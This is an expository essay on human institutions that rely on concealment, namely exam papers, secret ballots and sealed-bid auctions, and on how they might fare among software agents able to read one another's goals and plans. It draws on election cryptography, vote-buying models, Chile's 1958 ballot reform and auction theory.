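# Human institutions that depend on concealment, and what full transparency between agents would do to them

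## What institutions hide, from whom and for how long

Many human institutions depend on concealment, which here means any arrangement that keeps a fact, choice or plan from someone who would act differently if they knew it. Voters mark their ballots behind a screen, firms submit bids in sealed envelopes, and negotiators keep quiet about the price they would really accept. Trade secrets, insurance and ordinary privacy depend on similar arrangements. All of these institutions developed among people, who cannot read one another's thoughts directly. Software agents may not have that limitation, since one program can in principle inspect another's code or internal state. It is an open question which of these institutions would still work among agents that did so.

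Exams are among the simplest cases. The questions must stay secret from the candidates until the exam begins, and afterwards anyone may read them. In 2026, papers for Malaysia's national school-leaving exam, the SPM, leaked from a safe inside a vault. The Straits Times, in *3 teachers arrested over Malaysia’s national exam paper leak* (2026), reported that one teacher had the combination to the safe and another held the key to the vault. According to police, camera footage showed the teacher with the combination entering the vault alone, and a friend whose child was sitting the exams got the papers from him. Police arrested all three.

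The authorities then ordered more than 420,000 candidates to resit five papers in January, and postponed three others that the candidates had not yet taken. The ministry's reason, according to Hassan (2026) in *Malaysia’s exam leak leaves students demoralised and parents angry*, was that it had no way of knowing how many students had seen the leaked pages. Even if very few had, the examiners could not tell them from the rest, so a good mark on those papers was poor evidence of what any candidate had learned. The director of the Examinations Syndicate cited validity and reliability as well as fairness. Sending the questions to every candidate would have removed the unfair advantage, but the papers would then have measured who could memorise a few answers.

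### Five hidden things

Institutions conceal plans, such as the questions an examiner has chosen for an exam but not yet asked. They also conceal choices, valuations, know-how and personal facts, but from different people and for different lengths of time.

| Hidden thing | Example | Who must not know | Until when | May the holder reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choice | A vote | Anyone who could reward or punish the voter | Indefinitely | The voter may talk about it, but must not be able to prove it |
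| A valuation | The most a buyer would pay | The seller and rival buyers | Until the deal closes, or longer if the parties will deal again | Yes, usually at the holder's own cost |
| A plan | An exam paper, or a tax office's list of returns to audit | The people whom the plan will test | Until the examiner or auditor acts | No, because the secrecy protects others |
| Know-how | A manufacturing process | Competitors | As long as it gives an advantage | The owner may license it, but employees may not pass it on |
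| A personal fact | A medical condition | Employers, insurers or neighbours, depending on the fact | Often for life | Usually yes, to people of the holder's choosing |

Whether concealment works often depends on who has the right to reveal. A voter with a receipt that proves to others how they voted could sell the vote or give in to a threat. Election rules therefore have to limit what voters can disclose as well as protect what they keep secret. One person's right to reveal can also weaken other people's concealment. If healthy insurance applicants may show their test results, an insurer will suspect that applicants who decline are less healthy.

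In a passage that Lee quotes in *Bok*, the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that control over secrecy protects four elements of autonomy: identity, plans, action and property. Personal facts, plans, choices and know-how match these fairly well. Valuations have no obvious place in the list, perhaps because Bok was asking what people need to remain "sane or free", and hiding the highest price a buyer would pay mostly protects the buyer's money.

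### Secrecy, privacy, anonymity and opacity

Bok defines secrecy as intentional concealment or, in the wording that Lee reproduces, deliberately blocking information from reaching someone. Privacy is "the condition of being protected from unwanted access by others", and *Bok privacy* quotes Bok as including physical access and attention as well as access to personal information. A company's recipe can therefore be secret without being private, while someone whose neighbours politely look away has privacy without keeping any secret. Concealment is only one way to protect privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Margaret Mead and other anthropologists on cultures that protect it through seclusion or by restricting who may attend a ceremony. Bok also holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. That distinction is hard to apply in bargaining, where people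 withhold information and mislead at the same time.

Anonymity hides who did something but not what they did. *Buchrezension Book of Anonymity* (Criminologia, 2021), a review of a collection on the subject, accordingly treats identification as the opposite of anonymity. In a secret ballot, election officials publish every total but cannot connect a particular ballot paper with a particular name.

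Opacity requires no one to hide anything. The information exists, but observers cannot make it out. A large neural network is opaque in this sense, because its owner can copy every number in it and still not know what it will do next. *On Keeping Secrets* (Hunter, 2015), an analysis of information hiding by people and machines, distinguishes passive hiding, where an agent does not volunteer what it knows, from active hiding, where it refuses a request. It also distinguishes weak hiding, which makes information hard to reach, from strong hiding, which makes it essentially impossible to reach, as good cryptography does. From outside, opacity can look like weak hiding. The difference matters most when protection ends. A secret ends when somebody breaks in or talks, whereas opacity can end because a stranger has built a better instrument, and the people who relied on it may not notice.

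### What transparent agents could read

Full transparency here means that every agent can read and verify every other agent's goals, plans and knowledge. Most realistic arrangements fall short of this in four ways.

An agent's goals, plans, code and record of past acts each reveal something different. Its goals show what it wants but not what it will do on a given day, while its plans show its next move. Its code contains both in principle, though a reader may be unable to extract either. Its record of past acts reveals the least, and is the only one of the four that people already routinely check about one another.

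Reading can be mutual or one-sided. Under one-sided transparency, one party reads the other without being read in return, roughly as an employer does when monitoring staff computers. Reading can also happen before or after an act. Someone who reads a plan in advance can block or exploit it, while someone who reads it afterward can only reward or punish. An exam paper therefore needs to stay secret only until the exam is over, but a vote needs to stay secret long after the count because a local boss could still retaliate.

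The remaining distinction is between what a reader has verified and what the other party only claims. When a seller says that $500 is their lowest price, buyers give the claim little weight. But if the buyer's agent finds that figure in the instructions of the seller's agent, and can confirm that the seller's agent runs on those instructions, the buyer knows the seller's limit.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list information asymmetries among seven factors that make groups of AI agents dangerous, because private information can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict. Their research directions on commitment and trust include mutual simulation and transparency. The same list includes privacy-preserving monitoring, which suggests that they do not expect agents to disclose everything.

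### When more information does harm

A theorem in Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) supports giving more information to someone who decides alone. An experiment here is anything whose outcome depends, with known probabilities, on an unknown state of the world. The decision maker sees the outcome, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the state. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, the decision maker can attain with it every pattern of expected losses attainable with the other. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the first experiment's outcome yields a result with the same probabilities as the second's in every state.

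The simplest instance compares some evidence with none. Write u(a) for the payoff from action a, and s for the signal that the evidence supplies. Then

E[ max over a of E(u(a) | s) ] ≥ max over a of E(u(a)).

The right-hand side is the expected payoff from the best action chosen before any signal arrives. The left-hand side is the expected payoff when the decision maker chooses again after each signal. The old action is always still available, so the average cannot fall. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument, earlier than Savage or Blackwell, in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The argument requires that the evidence be free and that the decision maker's preferences not change. Wheeler also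 argues that people who can give only a range of probabilities, rather than a single figure, may have reason to refuse free evidence even when no one else is involved.

The freedom to ignore information is worth much less when other people are involved. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) repeats an example in which a dealer draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses the colour aloud, then a second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each receives $2. If they differ, whoever is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each expects $3. When both know it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

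Knowing the colour has cost each player a dollar, and neither can get it back by ignoring the card, because restoring the old split would require one of them to name the wrong colour on purpose and win nothing. If only the second player knows the colour, the first is right half the time, and the second player wins $4 on average while the first wins $1. The second player would therefore like to be the only one who sees the card, but would rather that neither see it than that both do.

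Information can even harm the only person who receives it. Wheeler works through a case from the economist Martin Osborne in which one player has a safe option and two gambles. There are two equally likely states of the world, and in each a different gamble yields 3 while the other yields nothing. Without knowing the state, she expects 1.5 from either gamble, so she takes the safe option, which gives her 2 as long as her partner cooperates. He does, because he gains when she plays safe. Now suppose she learns the state and he knows she has learned it. He expects her to take the winning gamble, which would leave him with nothing if he cooperated, so he switches to an option that guarantees him 1. Her payoff falls to 1.5 at most. She would promise to disregard what she knows, but he has no reason to believe her. If he could read and verify her plan, the promise might be enough. Program equilibrium,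 a stable pair of programs that each read the other's code before acting, is based on this possibility.

How often extra information does harm depends on how far the players' interests coincide. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, construct games in which information helps everyone, helps only its recipient, helps only the other player, or hurts both. *Positive value of information in games* identifies a class in which all players gain from knowing more, broadly those where one outcome is best for everyone. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information cannot hurt the player who gets it if the players start from common beliefs. Most institutions lie between these extremes. A buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. People insuring against the same danger all want cover, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer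 showed that early news of who will suffer the loss can destroy the bargain for all of them.

*Strategic Commitment to Forgo Information* concludes from laboratory experiments that its subjects understood that having information could leave them worse off when someone else would react to it. Paired subjects chose whether to learn, for free, which of two games they were about to play, and each subject's partner heard of the choice before play began. In the auction experiment of *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, bidders who did not know one another's valuations earned more than bidders who did.

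### The argument that transparency breaks institutions

None of this shows that any particular institution would fail among transparent agents. An argument to that effect needs three premises:

1. The institution achieves its purpose only while some party does not know some fact.
2. Transparent agents would know that fact.
3. Nothing else does the work of the concealment.

The institution therefore stops achieving its purpose. The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise, and the weak premise may differ between a ballot and an auction.

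A version of the institution that works in the open would refute premise 1. Some examinations come close to working this way. A teacher who sets a long essay and announces the question weeks ahead still learns something about the students, although announcing the questions early would ruin a multiple-choice test.

Premise 2 fails if the fact lies beyond what the agents can read, so the four lines of transparency matter here. Candidates who could read an examiner's mind would know the questions as soon as the examiner wrote them, even if the paper were locked away. But if a machine draws the questions from a large bank when the exam starts, nobody knows beforehand which ones will appear, so there is nothing to read. Premise 2 may also be false if agents gain access only after the act, or if that access gives them only unverified claims.

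A critic who rejects premise 3 has to produce a substitute for concealment. The two card players could recover their $3 each, with the card face up, by signing a binding agreement to toss a coin for who names the wrong colour. A law might let an insurer know a medical fact but forbid it to use that fact to set prices. An examiner who could read directly what each candidate had learned would not need secret questions. But the substitute has to work under the same transparency that removed the concealment. Encryption, for example, achieves little if everyone can inspect the memory of the agent that holds the key.

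People built these institutions for one another, and because people are poor at reading one another's thoughts, they wrote rules of concealment mainly for things others could otherwise find out. Election law describes the booth and the ballot paper in detail because a bystander could otherwise watch the voter make the mark. Negotiators have not needed similar rules to hide the lowest price they would accept, because the other side couldn't see it anyway. A survey of written rules will therefore miss some of the concealment an institution relies on.

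## The secret ballot: votes that nobody can prove

A voting booth stops other people from seeing how someone votes, but a voter who could prove their choice might still sell their vote or give in to a threat. Cryptographers who work on electronic voting therefore distinguish three levels of protection.

### Secrecy, receipts and coercion

Ballot secrecy, the weakest of the three, means that the voting system reveals nothing about individual choices beyond what the result itself reveals. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes the usual test, which compares two elections. In one, Alice votes for X and Bob for Y. In the other, they swap votes, and everything else, including the totals, stays the same. The system keeps ballots secret if an attacker cannot tell which election took place.

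Receipt-freeness means that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. Someone leaving an ordinary booth can tell a vote buyer anything, and the buyer cannot check. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that earlier cryptographic schemes let voters carry receipts away, which made it practical to buy votes. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) requires that voters be unable to prove their votes even if they collude with the buyer and break the voting rules to produce proof.

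Coercion resistance is stronger than receipt-freeness. It lets a voter pretend to obey a coercer while voting freely, without the coercer being able to tell. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2006), in *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting*, distinguish the two properties by when the coercer acts. Receipt-freeness assumes that the voter hands over evidence afterwards, whereas coercion resistance assumes that the coercer can give instructions during the vote. A coercer does not always need to know the vote. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, list three alternatives: keeping the voter from voting, taking over the voter's credentials, and forcing a vote for a random candidate.

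The definition in *Risk-Limiting Tallies* requires that, for every vote c a voter may wish to cast, there is a strategy ψ such that, whatever strategy φ the attacker uses, the voter casts c and the attacker cannot tell that the voter disobeyed. Because ψ comes before φ in the definition, the same ψ has to work against every possible instruction. Cryptographers have found it hard to turn this idea into a precise standard. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a survey of four prominent definitions judged all but one unsuitable.

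Postal voting meets the weaker tests more easily than the strongest, because a postal system can give voters no receipt and still leave them open to coercion. As *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) points out, most definitions of receipt-freeness assume that people vote in private. But a relative can watch someone vote at home, or demand the completed ballot and the signed envelope.

### The official ballot paper

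For paper elections, much of the solution was to have the government print the ballots. The Australian ballot, which dates from 1856, lists every candidate on a single government paper. The voter marks it alone in a polling place, where officials can make sure that nobody else sees it, even someone the voter wants to show it to.

Where parties printed their own ballots, others could often see a voter's choice before the ballot reached the box. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) gives examples. In nineteenth-century Germany, voters had to get a ballot from a candidate or his agents, and a poor man might find that only the squire's candidate had any to give. French ballots differed in thickness, colour and size, so officials could work out how people had voted and tell their landlords or employers. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872. France introduced an effective secret ballot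 in 1913, though not the Australian ballot, and Colombia first used the equivalent of the Australian ballot in 1990.

### Why a buyer wants proof

The usual argument for the secret ballot is that nobody can enforce a contract to sell a vote. A voter who has taken the money loses nothing by voting as they please, so a buyer who foresees this will not pay. Threats fail for the same reason. The argument assumes that the buyer has nothing else worth checking and that voters believe the ballot is secret, but neither assumption always holds.

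The ballot hides how people vote but seldom whether they vote. In almost every US state, anyone can consult the voter file, which typically records who took part (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2025, *Privacy Violations in Election Results*). A party can therefore pay its supporters to turn out, or its opponents to stay at home, and check that they complied. Ascencio and Chang review research describing both practices in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* Both are cruder than buying votes, because the party has to guess people's loyalties. Keeping an opponent at home also shifts the margin by only one vote, while converting that opponent would shift it by two.

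A buyer can also pay according to published results, for instance by promising a village a new road if its polling station votes the way the buyer wants. But everyone gets the road or nobody does, and in a polling station with 500 voters, one vote will rarely decide the result. The promise therefore gives each person little reason to change their vote. The method works better when officials publish results for smaller groups.

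Doubt about secrecy may be enough to make vote buying work. Ascencio and Chang asked 1,043 people in Mexico to imagine an election in which a broker for the rival candidate either did or did not offer them goods. They then asked how likely it was that the broker could find out how they had voted. Among those with no offer, 40.5% answered "not likely at all" and 11.8% answered "very likely". Among those with an offer, the shares were 34.0% and 16.3%. In their model, voters are unsure whether a candidate can monitor them, and paying is worthwhile only for a candidate who can, so an offer is evidence of monitoring. Laboratory subjects who received a transfer were also more likely to doubt secrecy and to vote for the candidate who had paid.

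The survey effect is modest and concerns an imaginary election, so it cannot show how many real votes are affected this way. But it means that even a perfectly secret ballot can fail to protect people who don't trust it.

### A majority for three cents

Open voting can make votes very cheap to buy. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2000) considers an outsider who wants a committee to approve a proposal that all its members oppose. Suppose the committee has three members, the proposal needs two votes, and each member loses $10 if it passes. A yes vote is decisive if exactly one other member also votes yes. The outsider offers each member $11 for a decisive yes vote, one cent for any other yes vote, and nothing for a no vote.

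| Other members voting yes | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.01 |
| One | $0 | −$10 + $11 = $1 |
| Both | −$10 | −$10 + $0.01 = −$9.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all three members vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the briber pays three cents for a decision that costs the members $30. Promising each other beforehand to vote no does not help, because each member does better by breaking the promise. The offer works only if members believe the briber would pay out $22 if exactly two of them voted yes. A briber they think is rich can therefore get the decision for less than one they think is poor.

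A unanimity rule defeats the scheme because every yes vote is decisive, so the briber must compensate all three members. Secrecy also helps, because if the committee announces only whether the proposal passed, the briber can't base payments on how each member voted. Dal Bó shows that the cheapest reliable method is then to promise two members slightly more than $10 each if the proposal passes, which raises the cost from three cents to just over $20.

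Suppose the committee holds a secret ballot but publishes the count. A 3–0 result still reveals every vote, but the three-cent scheme fails because after a 2–1 result the briber cannot tell who voted no and would have to pay that member $11 too. A member who expected the other two to vote yes would then vote no and collect the $11, and the proposal would still pass. Dal Bó proves that no scheme based on vote totals can capture a committee of three for almost nothing. Larger committees are less safe in theory, but the schemes that work against them require every member to know all the offers and reason through them correctly.

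The three-cent cost also depends on paying each member according to how the others voted. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) rules out such payments and assumes that members know only their own losses. If those losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and $10, the paper's result implies that the briber can be certain of winning by offering each of the three members just under $3, or about $8.90 in total. Buying only two votes would cost $20, because each bribed member is more likely to be decisive when the third is not bribed, and so demands more. At $8.90, capture costs far more than three cents but still little compared with the harm it does.

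### Chile's 1958 reform

Chile is an unusually clear test of what happens when landlords can no longer see how their workers vote. Before 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. Landowners often chose which ballot to hand their workers and took them to the polling place. A law of 31 May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot listing all the parties.

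The workers most exposed to this pressure were the *inquilinos*, permanent farm workers who lived on their landlord's estate. Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, explain the landlord's power with a simple condition. He can dictate a worker's vote without raising his pay if

R ≥ p + σ,

where R is the amount by which the job beats the worker's next best option, p is what a party would pay the worker directly for his vote, and σ is what voting for his own party is worth to him. Most *inquilinos* were better off on the estate than they would have been elsewhere, so R was large and eviction was a serious threat.

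In the earlier paper, Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. The right-wing share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with fewer *inquilinos* than the median, and by 30.3 points in those with more. In the province of Colchagua, it fell from 70.2% to 22.5%. Before the reform, municipalities with more *inquilinos* had voted more heavily for the right, but by 1965 that relationship had disappeared.

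The number of registered voters also grew in those eight years, and the Christian Democrats won support in the countryside with a programme of reform. A national swing cannot explain why the right lost almost twice as much support in areas with many tied workers, but if the Christian Democrats appealed especially to farm workers, that might explain some of the gap.

Land prices provide separate evidence. If owning an estate brought control over votes that landlords could exchange for favours, buyers should have been willing to pay for that control. Baland and Robinson collected the asking prices of 1,117 farms advertised in the newspaper *El Mercurio* between August 1956 and December 1960. After the reform, the average price per hectare, adjusted for inflation, fell by 36%, and prices fell furthest in provinces with many *inquilinos*. In their working paper, Baland and Robinson attribute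 a fall of 24.8% to the loss of control over votes. The abstract of the final article, reproduced in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, gives a fall of about 26% in areas where such ties between landlord and worker predominated.

These are asking prices from a period of high inflation, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. Fear of land reform might also have depressed the market, but Baland and Robinson argue that landowners had little reason to expect expropriation before the late 1960s, and share prices rose slightly after the conservative victory in the 1958 presidential election. As a rough check, they also used the prices parties had paid for votes in the 1910s to estimate that the votes of the *inquilinos* alone were worth between 3.7% and 13.2% of the value of a large farm, and the votes of all its workers between 10.1% and 41%. An effect of 26% is plausible if landlords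 controlled the votes of more people than just the *inquilinos*.

### What published results give away

A national election is too large to be unanimous, but officials usually publish results for much smaller groups. If all ten people who voted in person in a precinct chose the same presidential candidate, anyone with the voter file can find their names and know how they voted. Kuriwaki and colleagues call this vote revelation. For a group of N voters, in which w_h is the chance that any one of them supports candidate h, the expected number of revealed votes is

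E[R] = N × Σ (w_h)^N.

A group of one always reveals its member's vote. With two candidates and a 70–30 split, a group of ten reveals about 0.28 votes on average, and a group of 22 reveals fewer than 0.01.

Kuriwaki and colleagues measured how often published election results reveal individual votes, using the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where almost 2.1 million people voted. The county reports results by precinct and method of voting, which revealed at least one choice for 0.05% of voters. Some activists and officials also want to release an anonymous record of every ballot, so that the public can check the count. That would have revealed at least one choice, among roughly 60 contests, for 0.17% of voters, or 3,492 people.

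Most of them belonged to very small groups. About 86% had cast provisional ballots or ballots limited to federal offices. Officials offer provisional ballots to people missing from a precinct's register, for example, and Arizona gives federal-only ballots to voters who have not shown proof of citizenship. Reporting these ballots together in larger groups would remove most of the risk. To protect everyone by suppressing small groups' results instead, the county would have to redact groups of up to 31 voters, affecting more than 11,000 ballots that were never at risk. Officials would still see the unanimous groups before redacting them, and secret ballots are meant to protect voters from the government too.

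These figures concern voters who want privacy. Kuriwaki and colleagues deliberately leave out voters who reveal their own choices, and a full release of ballot records could help such voters sell their votes. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* describes how a coercer can assign each voter a distinctive pattern of choices before the election, then look for that pattern in the published records. Ten minor yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 patterns. A county could therefore do very well on these measures of ballot secrecy while publishing records that let voters prove how they voted.

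### Votes on a blockchain

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is run by its members through votes on a blockchain, and members with more tokens have more voting weight. Most DAOs either publish each vote immediately or encrypt it only until voting closes. Temporary encryption stops members from copying influential holders, but a vote buyer can still check the votes afterwards and pay accordingly.

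Buyers have taken advantage of this. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) values the vote-buying market at Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange protocol, at more than $250 million. LobbyFi, a vote-buying service, controls 8–14% of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum, a blockchain network. This trade is conducted openly, whereas in most national elections vote buying is a crime that people commit in private.

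Making the ballots secret would not be enough, because weighted totals can reveal how individuals voted in a way that ordinary totals do not. If Alice holds 1.2 tokens and everyone else holds exactly one, she voted for the side whose total ends in .2. Breckenridge and colleagues took 3,844 real proposals from 31 DAOs and tried to recover the votes using only the totals and the list of holdings, as if the ballots had been secret. They began with the largest holders, since someone with 1,000 tokens cannot have voted for an option that received 900. They then searched for a unique combination of the remaining holdings that matched the published totals, which is feasible for up to about 45 voters. They recovered at least one voter's choice in 81.0% of proposals and every choice in 29.2%.

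Their remedy is to add random noise to the published totals while still announcing the true winner. To judge it, they define B-privacy as the smallest budget with which a briber can achieve a given chance of success. A voter who would lose U if the proposal passed will accept a bribe b when

U ≤ αb / Δ.

Here Δ is how much the voter's own ballot changes the chance of defeat, and α is how much more likely the voter is to be paid after voting yes than after voting no. When votes are public, α is 1. If U is $10 and Δ is 0.1, a bribe of $1 is enough. If noise reduces α to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the briber has to offer $4, because the published total is now poor evidence of how the voter voted.

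Across real proposals, adding noise to the vote totals raised the cost of bribery 4.1-fold on average, but only where changing the result would have taken at least five voters. In many DAOs, one or two very large holders can decide the outcome, and a briber can usually infer their votes from the result, however much noise is added.

Technology can also strengthen the buyer's side. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a prototype of what they call a Dark DAO, an organisation for buying votes in secret. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs known code on data its owner cannot see. The enclave controls how members' tokens vote, so it can pay members only if they vote as directed, and it hides from everyone else who has joined. The seller cannot take the money and secretly vote the other way, which is the freedom that coercion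 resistance is supposed to protect. Austgen and colleagues did not consider this a current threat, because a few large holders dominated most DAOs in 2023 and nobody needed to bribe many small holders. They expected the danger to grow as ownership spread.

### Who should vote in the open

John Stuart Mill defended open voting in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that a vote is a trust, because it gives the voter power over other people. Voters therefore have a duty to use it for the public good, and the public is entitled to see whether they do. Mill feared that secrecy would encourage people to treat the vote as their own property and use it selfishly. He accepted the secret ballot as the lesser evil where powerful men could coerce voters, but he thought that coercion by landlords and employers had declined in Britain and that selfishness had become the greater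 danger.

The economist David Ricardo had put the opposing case in 1824. He wrote of a tenant whose landlord could ruin him for voting the wrong way: "It is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord." Open voting makes people answerable to whoever can hurt them most, which is seldom the public. Britain adopted the secret ballot eleven years after Mill's book appeared. Events in Chile suggest that Mill was too quick to treat coercion as a problem of the past, at least outside Britain.

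Mill's principle fits legislators much better, because the people watching them include the constituents they are supposed to serve. Dal Bó's model shows when this scrutiny is enough. Suppose again that each of three members loses $10 if a bad proposal passes, and that losing office would cost each of them A. If votes are secret, constituents cannot tell who voted yes, so they replace all three members, and the briber has to pay two of them $10 + A each. If votes are public, only those who voted yes lose their seats. The briber can then either pay two members $10 + A each or use Dal Bó's trick on all three and compensate them only for their lost seats, for a total of 3A, whichever is cheaper.

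An ordinary voter answers to nobody, so A is zero, and bribery costs almost nothing when votes are public and $20 when they are secret. For a legislator who values a seat at $30, bribery costs $80 either way. Once A exceeds $20, bribery costs at least as much under public voting as under secret voting, and public voting also lets constituents remove members who took bribes and keep the honest ones. But if A is only $5, bribery costs $15 when votes are public and $30 when they are secret, so the committee should vote in secret.

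All this assumes that constituents can recognise a bad proposal. Dal Bó recommends secrecy where they cannot, or where they would push a member to favour one region over the whole. He points out that when he wrote, the European Central Bank, whose board members represent different countries, kept its votes secret, while the Bank of England published them.

### An agent that others can read

A vote buyer who can read an AI agent's decision rule, and who knows what information the agent had, can confirm how it voted without seeing its ballot. Using official ballot papers or destroying the ballots after the count does not prevent this. The same applies to a person who sends an agent to vote on their behalf, since the agent's instructions reveal what the person wanted.

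Readability is in some ways worse than an ordinary receipt, which proves one vote after it is cast. A buyer can check how a readable agent intends to vote before paying. The buyer can also see how much each agent cares about the outcome, and approach those that will sell for the least. Three readable committee members would be open to the three-cent bribe even if they voted by secret ballot, because the briber could read them to learn who voted yes and whether any vote was decisive. Coercion resistance fails almost by definition, because it requires a strategy for disobeying that the coercer cannot detect, and the coercer can read the agent's strategy.

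An agent could choose its vote partly at random, so that anyone reading its decision rule would learn only the probability of each vote. This lowers α and makes bribes more expensive, but the agent would sometimes vote against its own preference, and anyone who could later read its memory would learn how it voted.

Much depends on whether the reading is mutual. If only the briber can read others, voters gain no knowledge they could use to defend themselves. Under full transparency, they could read the briber too, so they would know whether an offer was genuine, and a candidate who could not check votes could not frighten them by pretending to. They could also read one another. Dal Bó finds that members who can bind themselves to penalties for voting yes can raise the price of a bribe, and agents that can verify one another's plans may find such agreements easier to make than people do. Three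 committee members might manage it, but in an electorate of millions, enough voters would have to join the agreement to deny the briber a majority.

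## Sealed-bid auctions: what rivals and sellers must not see

A sealed bid mostly needs to stay secret until the deadline, unlike a ballot, which has to stay secret long after the count. Before the deadline, a rival who reads the bid can undercut it, and the auctioneer can use it to raise the price. If bidders have formed a ring, agreeing not to compete, members who can read one another's bids can check that nobody is cheating.

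The highest bidder wins a sealed-bid auction and pays either their own bid (in a first-price auction) or the second-highest bid (in a second-price auction). Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, showed that bidders in a second-price auction do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. A bidder who values it at 70 gains nothing by bidding 60, because the price depends on the other bids, and she misses a profitable purchase if the best rival bid is 65. If she bids 80, the only extra auctions she wins are those where the price is above 70 and she loses money.

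In a first-price auction, a bidder who offers exactly what the item is worth to them makes no profit by winning. Bidders therefore offer less, which is called bid shading. How much to shade depends on what they expect rivals to bid.

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only bidders, and each values the item at some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only their own value. If Ben bids half his value, Ann's bid of b wins whenever his value is below 2b, which has a probability of 2b/100. If her value is v, her expected profit is

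(v − b) × 2b/100,

which is greatest when b = v/2. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so neither can do better than bid half. The bidder with the higher value always wins. That higher value averages 66.7, so the seller can expect 33.3. A second-price auction brings in the same amount on average, because the price is then the lower of the two values, which averages 33.3.

### When one bidder sees the other's bid

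Now suppose an official shows Ben Ann's bid and lets him win by matching it. Ben will match whenever the item is worth at least b to him, so Ann wins only if his value is below b. Her expected profit at every possible bid halves to (v − b) × b/100, so her best bid is still v/2.

The price is now always Ann's bid, which averages 25. Ben also wins some auctions in which Ann values the item more. If Ann values it at 80 and bids 40, Ben wins whenever his value is 40 or more. Across all possible values, the bidder with the lower value wins a quarter of the time.

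| What the parties can see | Expected price | How often the lower-value bidder wins | Ann's expected profit | Ben's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own values | 33.3 | Never | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Ben sees Ann's bid and may match it | 25 | 25% | 8.3 | 29.2 |
| Ann and Ben know both values | 33.3 | Never | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| The seller knows both values and names a final price | 66.7 | Never | 0 | 0 |

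If Ann and Ben both know both values, the one with the higher value wins by bidding about as much as the other would pay. The expected price is again 33.3, and everyone does as well on average as with sealed bids. The harm here comes from the leak being one-sided, so a second leak in the other direction would undo it. But a seller who knows both values, and can credibly refuse any bid below the higher one, can take the whole profit.

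These results assume that Ann and Ben care only about average profit, that their values are unrelated, and that neither would change their mind about the item's worth on learning the other's bid. The third row of the table also assumes that the weaker bidder keeps competing despite being sure to lose. Ann's unchanged bid depends on the even spread of values. For other distributions, *The effect of corruption on bidding behavior in first-price auctions* (Arozamena and Weinschelbaum, 2009) shows that corruption can make honest bidders bid more aggressively, less aggressively or the same. Its analysis also covers a right of first refusal, which legally gives one bidder Ben's advantage.

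More bidders would reduce the harm. If there were four bidders and one could match the best of the other three bids, the expected price would fall only from 60 to 56.3. But the example assumes that honest bidders still take part. If preparing a bid cost 10, Ann would enter a fair auction, where she expects to make 16.7, but not one where she expects to make 8.3, and Ben could then buy the item for almost nothing.

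Even without a leak, a first-price auction can pick the wrong winner. Ann and Ben shade their bids by the same proportion, but a bidder who is usually stronger than the rest may shade more and lose to someone with a lower value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies how much value is lost this way in auctions among AI agents. When values are independent, the winners' total value is at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of the highest possible. This guarantee approaches 100% as the values of the strongest few bidders become more alike.

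In laboratory auctions, leaks did roughly what the example predicts. In *Auctions with Leaks about Early Bids*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2017) had subjects bid in turn, with a known probability that the second bidder would see the first one's bid. In first-price auctions, leaks helped second bidders at the expense of first bidders and sellers. When leaks were likely, second-price auctions raised significantly more money. A truthful second-price bidder doesn't need the leaked information, since her best bid is her own value whatever her rival bids. But a bidder who sees that she will lose can still choose between a very low bid, which gives the winner a bargain, and a bid just below the winner's, which makes the winner pay almost the full bid.

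### Leaked bids in Russian procurement

A seller who wants a high price has little reason to leak rivals' bids to a single bidder. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel, 2026) proves this for a model of Ethereum, a blockchain on which specialist firms bid for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. If only one firm is fast enough to respond to a leaked bid, it will pay exactly that bid, whereas without the leak it might have offered more. If two or more firms are fast enough, the seller does leak, because those firms have to beat both the leaked bid and one another. Even then, a seller who can make a binding promise beforehand does best to promise not to leak. When a single favourite receives the bids, the likely source is therefore an employee or official who gains if the favourite wins.

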